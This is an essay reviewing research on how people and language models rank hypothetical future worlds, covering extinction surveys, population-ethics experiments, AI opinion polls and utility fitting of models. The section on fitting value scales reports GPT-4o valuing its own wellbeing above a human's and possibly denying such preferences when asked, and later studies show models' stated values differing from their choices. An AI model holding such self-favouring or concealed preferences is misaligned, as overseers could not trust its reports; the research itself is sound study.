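Flanigan and Si also object that pairwise comparisons miss values that apply to a whole pattern of decisions, not to any single one. For example, an egalitarian deciding which group should get the next kidney would consider who received the earlier ones, but a question about two patients leaves that out. This objection has less force for complete worlds, because each world includes the whole pattern. An evaluator who cares about equality can judge that pattern directly, as long as the description includes how good things are distributed.

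### A questionnaire for the six worlds

A workable survey might begin with a merge sort of six world descriptions, which takes at most eleven choices and allows the answers "equally good" and "can't decide". Suppose the evaluator puts World A first and World F last, with World E just above F. Standard gambles between A and E then give values for B, C and D, and a gamble between A and F gives a value for F. Each of these four values takes five answers, which adds twenty questions. Three ratio questions about A, B and C check the gambles, and repeating two of the early choices with the worlds in the opposite order checks her attention. The total is at most 36 short questions.

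If she ranks World D first, it replaces World A at the top of the scale. If she can't decide between C and D, the researcher should skip the gamble for one of them and record the conflict, because the gamble would force her to give a number she has just declined to give.

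## What members of the public answer

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might still have a long future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

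Parfit didn't ask for numbers, but his question is about where outcomes fall on a scale of value. If peace scores 100 and extinction 0, someone who agrees with him puts a war that kills 99% of people above 50, while someone who counts only the deaths puts it at 1. A person's answer to his question shows only whether they put the war above or below 50.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Philosophers often cited the prediction, but nobody tested it until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019). In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked British and American adults and Oxford students a version of the question, with 2,507 participants across three samples. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and left out the cause of the disaster. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

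Each participant first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

In the main British study, 1,251 participants each saw one of five versions:

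- **Control:** a catastrophe immediately kills 80% or 100% of the world's population.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras instead.
- **Sterilisation:** nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- **Reminder:** the outcomes are the same as in the control, but a note asks participants to remember the long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but not from extinction.
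- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. After the 80% catastrophe, the population first recovers to its original size. The extinction outcome adds that all human knowledge and culture disappear forever.

The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The last column covers a separate sample of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

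| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they saw the plain version. Schubert and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' focus on the victims, since killing 80% of humanity already produces most of the possible victims. When the victims are zebras, or nobody dies, participants feel less for the individuals and pay more attention to the loss of the species.

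The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the American sample, the sterilisation version scored only ten points above the control, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The zebra result could also arise because people value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals, in which case it is weak evidence of how they think about humans.

The reminder is more informative because it doubles the share in both countries without changing the three outcomes. Many people had evidently not considered the long term until someone mentioned it, although telling them what to consider may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The share rises further in the utopia version, but that version changes the worlds themselves, and an evaluator who cares about future generations should find extinction worse when it prevents a better future. In a blog post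 with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that the public's views on extinction may be relatively unstable. The section on evaluators discusses whether such shifts count as bias.

The control version also doesn't specify a world, which is the problem described earlier with "no catastrophe". In an initial study, 183 Americans rated how good the future would be if humanity survived. Their average rating was 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better. People in the control group were therefore probably comparing extinction with something like World B, whereas the utopia group compared it with something more like World A. People in the initial study who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51.

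The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, which was 17% of the British control group and about a third of the student control group. Some of these people may have thought a ruined world with survivors was worse than one with no survivors, and a ranking should record that view. Including them lowers the share of British respondents who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 19% in the control version and from 77% to 67% in the utopia version.

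A standard gamble would be a good check on these answers. Anyone who thinks the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying is the larger gap has put the 80% catastrophe below 50. By the logic of the previous section, she should prefer a coin toss between no catastrophe and extinction to 80% of humanity dying for certain. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would accept the coin toss, because it kills 50% on average. Many people who gave that answer would probably refuse, which would suggest that extinction troubles them more than their first answer implied.

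### How bad and how important extinction seems

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 2,147 participants, four in the United States and one in China. In three of the studies, they asked participants whether human extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
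|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Participants in the two countries gave very similar answers, although the Chinese sample was small and came from an online panel. More surprisingly, about a quarter of the participants thought extinction would be neither good nor bad. Taken literally, this answer means they consider the end of humanity no better or worse than whatever they think would happen otherwise.

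Most participants also pictured extinction as a catastrophe that kills everyone and involves a great deal of suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the pain is absent from World E, where everyone dies quickly and painlessly. People would therefore probably still call World E bad, but their ratings of extinction in general likely exaggerate how bad they would think World E is.

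How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how researchers ask. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When the 2024 sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants also disagreed more about its rank than about that of any other issue.

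The priority people give a disaster depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can prevent it, as well as how bad it would be, so people could give this ranking and still consider extinction very bad. Coleman and colleagues also asked about likelihood and prevention. In the 2022 sample, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% in the Chinese one. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

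If people compare expected harms and consider all problems equally easy to reduce, we can infer from these thresholds how bad they think extinction would be. Suppose someone thinks poverty is the most important problem now, but that extinction would overtake it at a probability of 30%. Then for them, 0.3 times the harm of extinction equals the harm of poverty, so extinction is only about 3.3 times as bad as poverty. Few people who had thought about everyone on Earth dying would defend that number.

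Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. This brought the median threshold for human extinction down from 20% to 9.5%. But the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so, counting only deaths, someone who would give top priority to a 50% risk of everyone in the city dying should do the same for a 0.006% risk of human extinction.

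The lower thresholds didn't change how participants divided resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but didn't change their priorities. One explanation Coleman and colleagues consider is that people's priorities are relatively fixed and don't depend much on their stated beliefs about likelihood and harm. Another is that participants already reasoned roughly in terms of expected value and learned nothing new. Whichever is right, a researcher can't infer the value people place on World E from the thresholds or the order of priorities.

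All this evidence dates from July 2022 to March 2024, and concern about AI may have changed people's answers since then. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But people can worry more because they think a disaster has become more likely, without changing their minds about how bad it would be.

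### Weighing happiness against suffering

The order of the six worlds depends partly on *k*, the extra weight an evaluator gives to suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The first three tested how people weigh suffering against happiness.

The first experiment described a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. Other participants considered people who were each happy for part of their lives and unhappy for the rest, and wanted them to be happy 75% of the time.

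Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To check, Caviola and colleagues described mild experiences of exactly equal intensity, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neutral. The average answer fell to 62% for people and 60% for time, or about 1.5 to 1. However, 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which amounts to giving happiness and suffering equal weight, so the average combines two rather different groups.

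With the invented figures used earlier, World B ranks above the empty World E at a ratio of 1.5 to 1 but below it at 3 to 1, while the order of the other worlds stays the same. If members of the public applied the 3 to 1 ratio to a world like World B, they would have to prefer extinction to life as it is, yet only 7–9% of the people in Coleman's samples called extinction good.

Another of the experiments casts doubt on whether people use a fixed weight. Participants saw a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), on which −1 and +1 were very mild unhappiness and happiness. Each participant then gave the percentage of happy people needed in one of four worlds.

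| | Extreme suffering (−100) | Mild suffering (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme happiness (+100)** | 72% | 62% |
| **Mild happiness (+1)** | 82% | 65% |

Participants asked for a larger share of happy people when the suffering was extreme or the happiness mild, but their answers changed much less than the total view requires. If everyone is at either +1 or −100, the total view requires 99% of people to be happy, and participants asked for 82%. If everyone is at either +100 or −1, it requires only 1%, and participants asked for 62%.

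The average answers imply inconsistent values of *k*. For the world with extreme happiness and extreme suffering, *k* is 2.6, meaning that suffering counts for 2.6 times as much as happiness. It is about 160 for extreme happiness and mild suffering, and about 0.05 for mild happiness and extreme suffering. Participants seem mostly to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, with a modest adjustment for how happy or unhappy everyone was. The "3 to 1" and "1.5 to 1" figures therefore summarize answers to particular questions. Using either as *k* for World F would assume a consistency that the four groups' answers didn't show.

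### Adding people, and bigger populations

On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, creating a new happy person does not make the world better. Caviola and colleagues tested whether the public agrees by asking participants to imagine a world of a million people with neutral lives, then add one person. On a scale where 4 meant no change, participants gave an average rating of 5.1 to adding an extremely happy person, 3.1 to adding an extremely unhappy one, and slightly above 4 to adding a neutral one. A second experiment found the same pattern for an empty world and a world of ten billion people, with larger effects in the empty world.

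Most participants count new people when the question is about them. This makes it less likely that the answers to Parfit's question come from a settled belief that only people alive now matter. More likely, people leave out future generations because nothing in Parfit's question brings them to mind, as the effect of the reminder also suggests.

Participants judged that adding the happy person improved the world about as much as adding the unhappy one worsened it, even though participants in the earlier experiments gave suffering more weight. Caviola and colleagues suggest that judging a change to a world may be different from judging the whole world. The answer scale may also be part of the reason. One extra person among a million is a small change, so someone who thinks the unhappy life is three times as bad as the happy one is good may still choose an answer one step from the middle of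 the scale in both cases.

The size of the population had a much weaker effect than the total view requires. In one experiment, participants chose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. Both would last for millions of years without problems with resources or overcrowding, and everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one).

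| Population sizes | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Participants wanted more happy people only up to a point, and on average they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. When the civilisations were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller one, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. This pattern resembles the bounded standard, which limits the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering. These participants would rate World D only a little better with twenty billion AI systems than with ten billion. However, some of them worried about crowding even though the instructions ruled it out.

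When population size and quality of life conflicted, participants usually gave more weight to quality. They preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 at +40, although total happiness is the same in both cases. They also tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50, although the larger population has 500,000 times as much total happiness. They still gave some weight to the total, preferring 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 at +100.

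Participants' concern for averages led to some strange answers about suffering. They compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with a world that contained the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −10. They tended to judge the second world better, even though it only adds people whose lives are not worth living. When asked in general terms about creating such people, they called it bad. Instructions to think carefully moved answers modestly towards the total view in these experiments, but most participants still preferred the world with the better average in this case. Adding a billion people in slightly milder pain would make World F look better to someone who judges by averages in this way.

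Some participants also had trouble with the scale. In the experiment comparing 1,000 people at +100 with larger populations, 159 of the 622 people recruited, about a quarter, failed a question about what level 0 meant on the scale they had just seen. Most of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Caviola and colleagues excluded these 159 people, but found a similar pattern of results with them included. A survey that uses World E as its zero should therefore check that people understand what zero means.

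A poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, compares whole futures more directly. People preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people at a time. The researchers interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue that goes beyond concern for anyone's welfare. If they are right, many people would object to World D because humanity ends there, however happy its AI systems are. None of the four standards of value used for the six worlds includes that objection.

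### Polls about a future with advanced AI

The experiments so far hardly mention AI. Opinion polls do, but they usually ask about policies or single features of the future. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports these results:

- 65% oppose a world without work, 20% welcome it and 15% are unsure.
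- 67% view an AI-run future negatively.
- 68% want humans to make all major decisions.
- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 72% oppose legal rights for AI.
- 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist.
- 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

Teslo concludes that Americans reject even the hopeful version of the future, and that developers are asking them to risk extinction for something they don't want. The argument is valid for anyone who ranks World C below World B and expects AI to lead to World C. Such a person should refuse a gamble between World C and World E, however small the chance of extinction, because they would be worse off even if extinction were avoided.

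The poll can't show how many people have that ranking. Someone who rates World A at 100, World B at 50, World C at 30 and World E at 0 may well view an AI-run future negatively, and so may someone who rates World C at −20 and would prefer extinction. The results are also consistent with support for World A, since people who want humans to make the major decisions have a reason to like it.

They do show that the description of World A should include whether people work, which it currently omits. If two-thirds of Americans dislike a world without work, this detail could change where they rank World A. Its effect may also depend on other features of that world. In an earlier Blue Rose survey, 12,000 Americans considered a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. According to The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, when asked who should own the machines,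 respondents most often chose an equal share for every citizen, and even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Respondents also preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Fewer than 30% of younger people and non-voters, the groups keenest on the idea, thought that being free to pursue their interests would be good.

These answers show what people would want if paid work disappeared, but not whether they would like that world if they got it. A better design would assign different people to one of four versions, with or without paid work and with wide or narrow ownership, and ask them to compare it with World B. If wide ownership raised ratings much more for a world without work than for a world with work, the researcher would know that people's objection to a world without work was partly about income and power.

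People may also be judging the path to such a world instead of the world itself. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for managing the displacement of whole industries. Someone with that worry could easily take "a world without work" to mean "you will lose your job".

Another of the firm's questions has the opposite fault of combining too many features. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that respondents chose between government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American technology companies. The second option mentioned beating the rest of the world, but also company profits and the loss of American jobs. Nearly 60% chose help for workers. The result doesn't show whether they cared most about helping workers,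 disliked the companies' profits or considered international competition unimportant.

The button question comes closest to a choice between worlds, because pressing the button would seem to lead to something like World B. But other polls give a different impression. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 American adults that September and found that people preferred to slow AI down, while very few wanted to stop it completely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% bad.

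Opinion may have shifted by November, but the questions also differ. Stopping AI completely could mean giving up today's systems, which could stay in use if AI only stopped advancing. Many respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States had to compete with China, and a button might appeal to them if they assumed it would stop China too. Describing World B in the question would remove both ambiguities, because in that world existing AI remains and nobody anywhere builds superintelligence.

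The Future of Life Institute's online poll on Tegmark's twelve scenarios did name alternative worlds. It also asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents, who chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI. Because of this self-selection, the poll may be a worse guide to what the public thinks than the Blue Rose poll, even though its sample is seven times as large. The Institute's later national survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, dealt with this problem but asked about other things, such as when superhuman AI will arrive and how likely it is to do serious harm.

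Even with a perfect sample, counting people's favourite scenarios doesn't show how they rank all of them. Conn's summary includes both a libertarian and an egalitarian utopia in which humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live together in peace. If 30% of people like the general idea and split equally between the two, each gets 15%, and a scenario that 20% choose and everyone else detests beats both. The count also doesn't show how people compare the scenarios they like least. Two people who choose the egalitarian utopia give the same answer even if one thinks life in the AI's zoo is better than extinction and the other thinks it is worse.

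## What specialists and AI models answer

People who work on AI risk have thought about these futures for longer than most of the public, so their value scales would be useful, but they have mostly published probabilities instead. AI models will answer thousands of questions about which state of the world is preferable, and researchers have built complete value scales from the answers. It is doubtful how far those scales reflect stable preferences.

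### A scale with seven classes

In 2022 two AI safety researchers proposed seven classes of outcome for the long-term future, most with a benchmark world. One of them then gave rough odds for each class if humanity never built superintelligence. The last column of the table leaves out aliens. It differs so much from the previous column because this researcher thinks a civilisation without superintelligence has an 80% chance of eventually losing its part of the universe to aliens, or to AI that aliens built.

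| Class | Benchmark | No superintelligence | No superintelligence, no aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | at least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | at least as good as a reachable universe full of splendid human civilisations, with far less pointless misfortune | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good | at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
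| Conscious meh | no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | no worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | about as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The benchmarks improve on adjectives because two people who disagree about what counts as a "utopia" can still agree on whether some future is better than a universe full of fairly happy people. But the benchmarks are too large to help much with Worlds A to F, each of which has only ten billion inhabitants at a time. If value grows with the number of good lives, Worlds A, C and D all fall far below "pretty good" and into "conscious meh", as does World B if it is better than nothing. World E is "unconscious meh" and World F is a weak dystopia.

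The researcher puts a number on the value of only the top class, which makes it hard to check the odds against their other judgements. They guess that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse than one with superintelligence that reliably pursues what people want. But if the future without superintelligence has a 3% chance of achieving at least 95% of the potential value, that chance alone is worth nearly 3% of the potential value. The future with superintelligence can then be at most about 35 times as good, unless the dystopias subtract a great deal. The researcher calls the odds off-the-cuff, so a mismatch is unsurprising, but it is visible only after assigning values to the classes.

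One reader started filling in probabilities but gave up, unsure whether "value" meant the reader's own values or the ones humanity would reach after long reflection. The reply was to use whatever the reader thinks is good. That is a fair instruction for one person, but two people who follow it may use different scales, in which case their probabilities of a "weak utopia" refer to different things.

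### What surveys of specialists asked

In May 2021 a two-question survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. They estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

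Only the first question specified a comparison world, one in which humanity makes an enormous effort on safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for what feels to them like 200 years. One respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, asked whether the second question was comparing a world in which AI does what its deployers want with what happens by default, or with a world that makes a serious effort to achieve this.

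Other respondents found "drastically less" ambiguous. It could describe the destruction of the world, or a future far better than the present that could have been better still, and one respondent chose an answer between those the two readings suggested. Another answered 50% to the second question but thought 15% might be closer if the question excluded futures that fall short only because AI never becomes capable enough.

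A second survey in 2021 went to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other", but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and about three-quarters of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

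The survey did not require respondents to say which scenario would be worst. Suppose a respondent assigns a 12% probability to a takeover that ends in World E and 12% to a slow loss of influence that ends in World C. If she rates World A at 100, World C at 60 and World E at 0, the takeover accounts for 12 points of expected loss and the slow decline for about 5. If she instead rates World C at 5, the two losses are nearly equal. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases.

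The survey's definition of catastrophe also included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One commenter objected that this lumps together futures with too much AI and futures with too little. World B, where nobody ever builds superintelligence, might count as a catastrophe under this definition.

The larger surveys mentioned earlier, of thousands of AI researchers and of 272 experts, also asked about likelihood. The best evidence on how bad people close to the subject consider extinction still comes from a small sample in Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study. These participants named existential risk as their most important cause, and they were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. They seem to differ from the public in their values as well as their forecasts. But they may have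 chosen the cause because they already held this view, and the study did not select them for expertise. Giving specialists the questionnaire for the six worlds would be an easy way to find out more.

### Fitting a value scale to an AI model

Researchers have gone much further with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The standard method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

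1. **Write the outcomes.** The main set has 500 short texts, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or a statement that AIs have gained the right to own property.
2. **Force a choice.** The model sees two outcomes, and the prompt asks which implied state of the world it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
3. **Swap the order and repeat.** A model that always picks whichever option comes first then scores 50%, which counts as having no preference.
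4. **Pick the next pairs.** Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program selects the ones likely to be most informative.
5. **Fit a utility function.** Each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, chosen to match the observed choices as closely as possible.
6. **Test it.** The fitted numbers have to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

The fifth step assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one question to the next, following a normal curve. The chance that outcome *i* beats outcome *j* is then

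P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 92% of the time. As with the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap means first of all that the choice is reliable, which need not mean that one outcome is much better.

Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 23 models. The more capable ones, measured by a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively and had fewer circular preferences, with cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest. A single utility function also predicted their choices better. When the options included gambles, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes in more capable models. Equality between the two is the defining property of the value scale in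 von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a ranking alone doesn't have it.

The results that drew the most attention were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They also put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If asked directly, the model may deny favouring one country's people over another's.

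Nobody had asked GPT-4o how many American lives equal one Japanese life. The researchers offered outcomes with various numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

and then worked out which numbers had equal utility. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference of only 2.3 in *b*. Raise that difference to 3 and the rate doubles to twenty to one. Fairly small errors in the utilities can therefore become large errors in the rates.

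On this curve, going from ten billion lives to twenty billion adds the same utility as going from one life to two. The curve often fits the models' answers very well, but I doubt anyone would defend it as a view about how much a larger population matters.

Most of these outcomes are also single facts rather than whole worlds. A model that chooses between a parrot and property rights for AIs has to fill in the rest of the world, as Karnofsky's respondents did when they rated single features of a utopia.

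### Whether the preferences are stable

The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. This shows that the answers are consistent when all the questions have the same form. Other researchers have tested models with questions in different forms.

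In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Four versions of the prompt said the choice came up while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and a fifth gave no writing task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes was similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two versions. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across versions was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions in the school essay version, in two regions in the video script version, and in none in the other three.

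Some of the largest swings may be artefacts, because the rates are ratios of utilities measured from "no change" at zero, and such ratios are erratic when a utility is close to zero. The typical swing is harder to dismiss, because the value of a life varied by a factor of nearly two even against a fixed large sum of money. Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings were most stable among world events such as nuclear war, and less stable where human lives or the AI's own survival were at stake. A model would therefore probably put World F last whatever it was writing, but its order for Worlds C and D might depend on the task.

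Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a different test on outcomes from the original set. They turned each of 100 outcomes into seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should prefer an improved version of that outcome at least as often. On average, preference for the outcome rose across the seven versions without a dip in only 60% of these comparisons. The models could identify the better version, since they picked it 97% of the time when comparing two versions of the same outcome.

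GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 54%, so size did not help in the way Mazeika and colleagues had reported. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 59% and 74%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%. The test is strict in that one different answer out of twenty can make an otherwise rising curve fail. However, a model also passes if it rejects every rung in favour of the unrelated statement. This may inflate the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which had unusually flat curves and the highest pass rate with reasoning, 80%.

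One explanation for such contradictions is that a model has several orderings. Suppose a third of its answers come from each of these:

- C, then D, then B
- D, then B, then C
- B, then C, then D

Each ordering is consistent on its own, but together the answers favour World C over D, D over B, and B over C, each two-thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, except that all the answers come from one evaluator.

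Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found this kind of pattern in seven openly available models. In nearly every case, the contradictions were too systematic to explain with one ordering plus random noise, and a mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill, describing the answers took only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B, between two and three for human participants, and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

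A model can need more than one ordering without having more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three orderings to compare the populations of American cities. Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the main one, which reflects confusion about a fact. If a model's answers about Worlds C and D split in a similar way, it might have two views of what AI lives are worth, or it might sometimes miss the sentence stating that the AI systems in World D are conscious. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the orderings represent.

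### What models say and what they choose

A model's answers about its values can also differ from its choices in a concrete case. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote dilemmas in which values conflict. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked test results, but reporting it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. The researchers counted each choice a model made as a win for the values behind it, and used the wins across 3,000 dilemmas to rank 16 values. They also asked two models directly which of two values mattered more.

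The two rankings had little in common, with a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but their choices put it first. The choices were more consistent than the direct answers. One weakness is that another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and labeled which values each action served, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

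*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that, in decisions with uncertain outcomes, preferences inferred from models' choices described their actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as an incentive to perform better, but this had no reliable effect.

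Nobody can run this check on future worlds, because no model gets to choose one. A model's ranking of the six worlds will always be a stated preference, so even a sensible ranking is poor evidence of what the model would do if it could bring one about.

### What a model's ranking is good for

The best use of a model is to test the questionnaire before people see it. Fifteen pairs of worlds, each shown in both orders and repeated twenty times, make 600 questions, and testing five wordings makes 3,000. Collecting that many answers from people would take a large survey, but a model can provide them cheaply, so a researcher can change a sentence and run the whole set again.

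This is a good way to find ambiguous wording. For example, the researcher can first run the earlier test, swapping World D for World E, on a model. If its choices stay the same, the sentence about consciousness may be too easy to miss. She can also use the ladders, improving life in World C one step at a time and checking that the share of choices for it never falls. If it does fall, she knows which step to reread.

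A model is less useful as a stand-in for a particular kind of person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers a model gives when it reads a description of someone's preferences and puts numbers on them. It found that none could. A researcher who asks a model to answer as a retired farmer or a committed utilitarian may learn which questions such people would find confusing, but shouldn't use the numbers.

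Nor is a model's own ranking an independent judgement to set beside those of the public and specialists. It depends on the text the model learned from, which includes a great deal of human writing about utopias, extinction and AI. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models grow more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Agreement among twenty models is then much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who reached their views separately. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging twenty of them is worth

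20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent models.

Developers' choices also affect how models answer. Chiu and colleagues took their 16 values from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models, and every leading model they tested ranked privacy first or second. They attribute this to a shared aim of the developers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members drawn from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios not used in the training. A company could use the same method to make a model rank World D above or below World C.

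## Finding and correcting bias in the evaluators

Bias in a ranking of future worlds is hard to detect because there is no known correct ranking to compare it with. If an AI engineer ranks World C second and a retired nurse ranks it fifth, one of them may be biased, or they may have different values.

### A test that needs no right answer

A researcher can still look for answers that change with something the evaluator agrees should not matter. Hardly anyone thinks the order in which two worlds are listed affects which is better, so if an evaluator chooses World A when it is listed first and rejects it when it is listed second, her values can't explain the difference.

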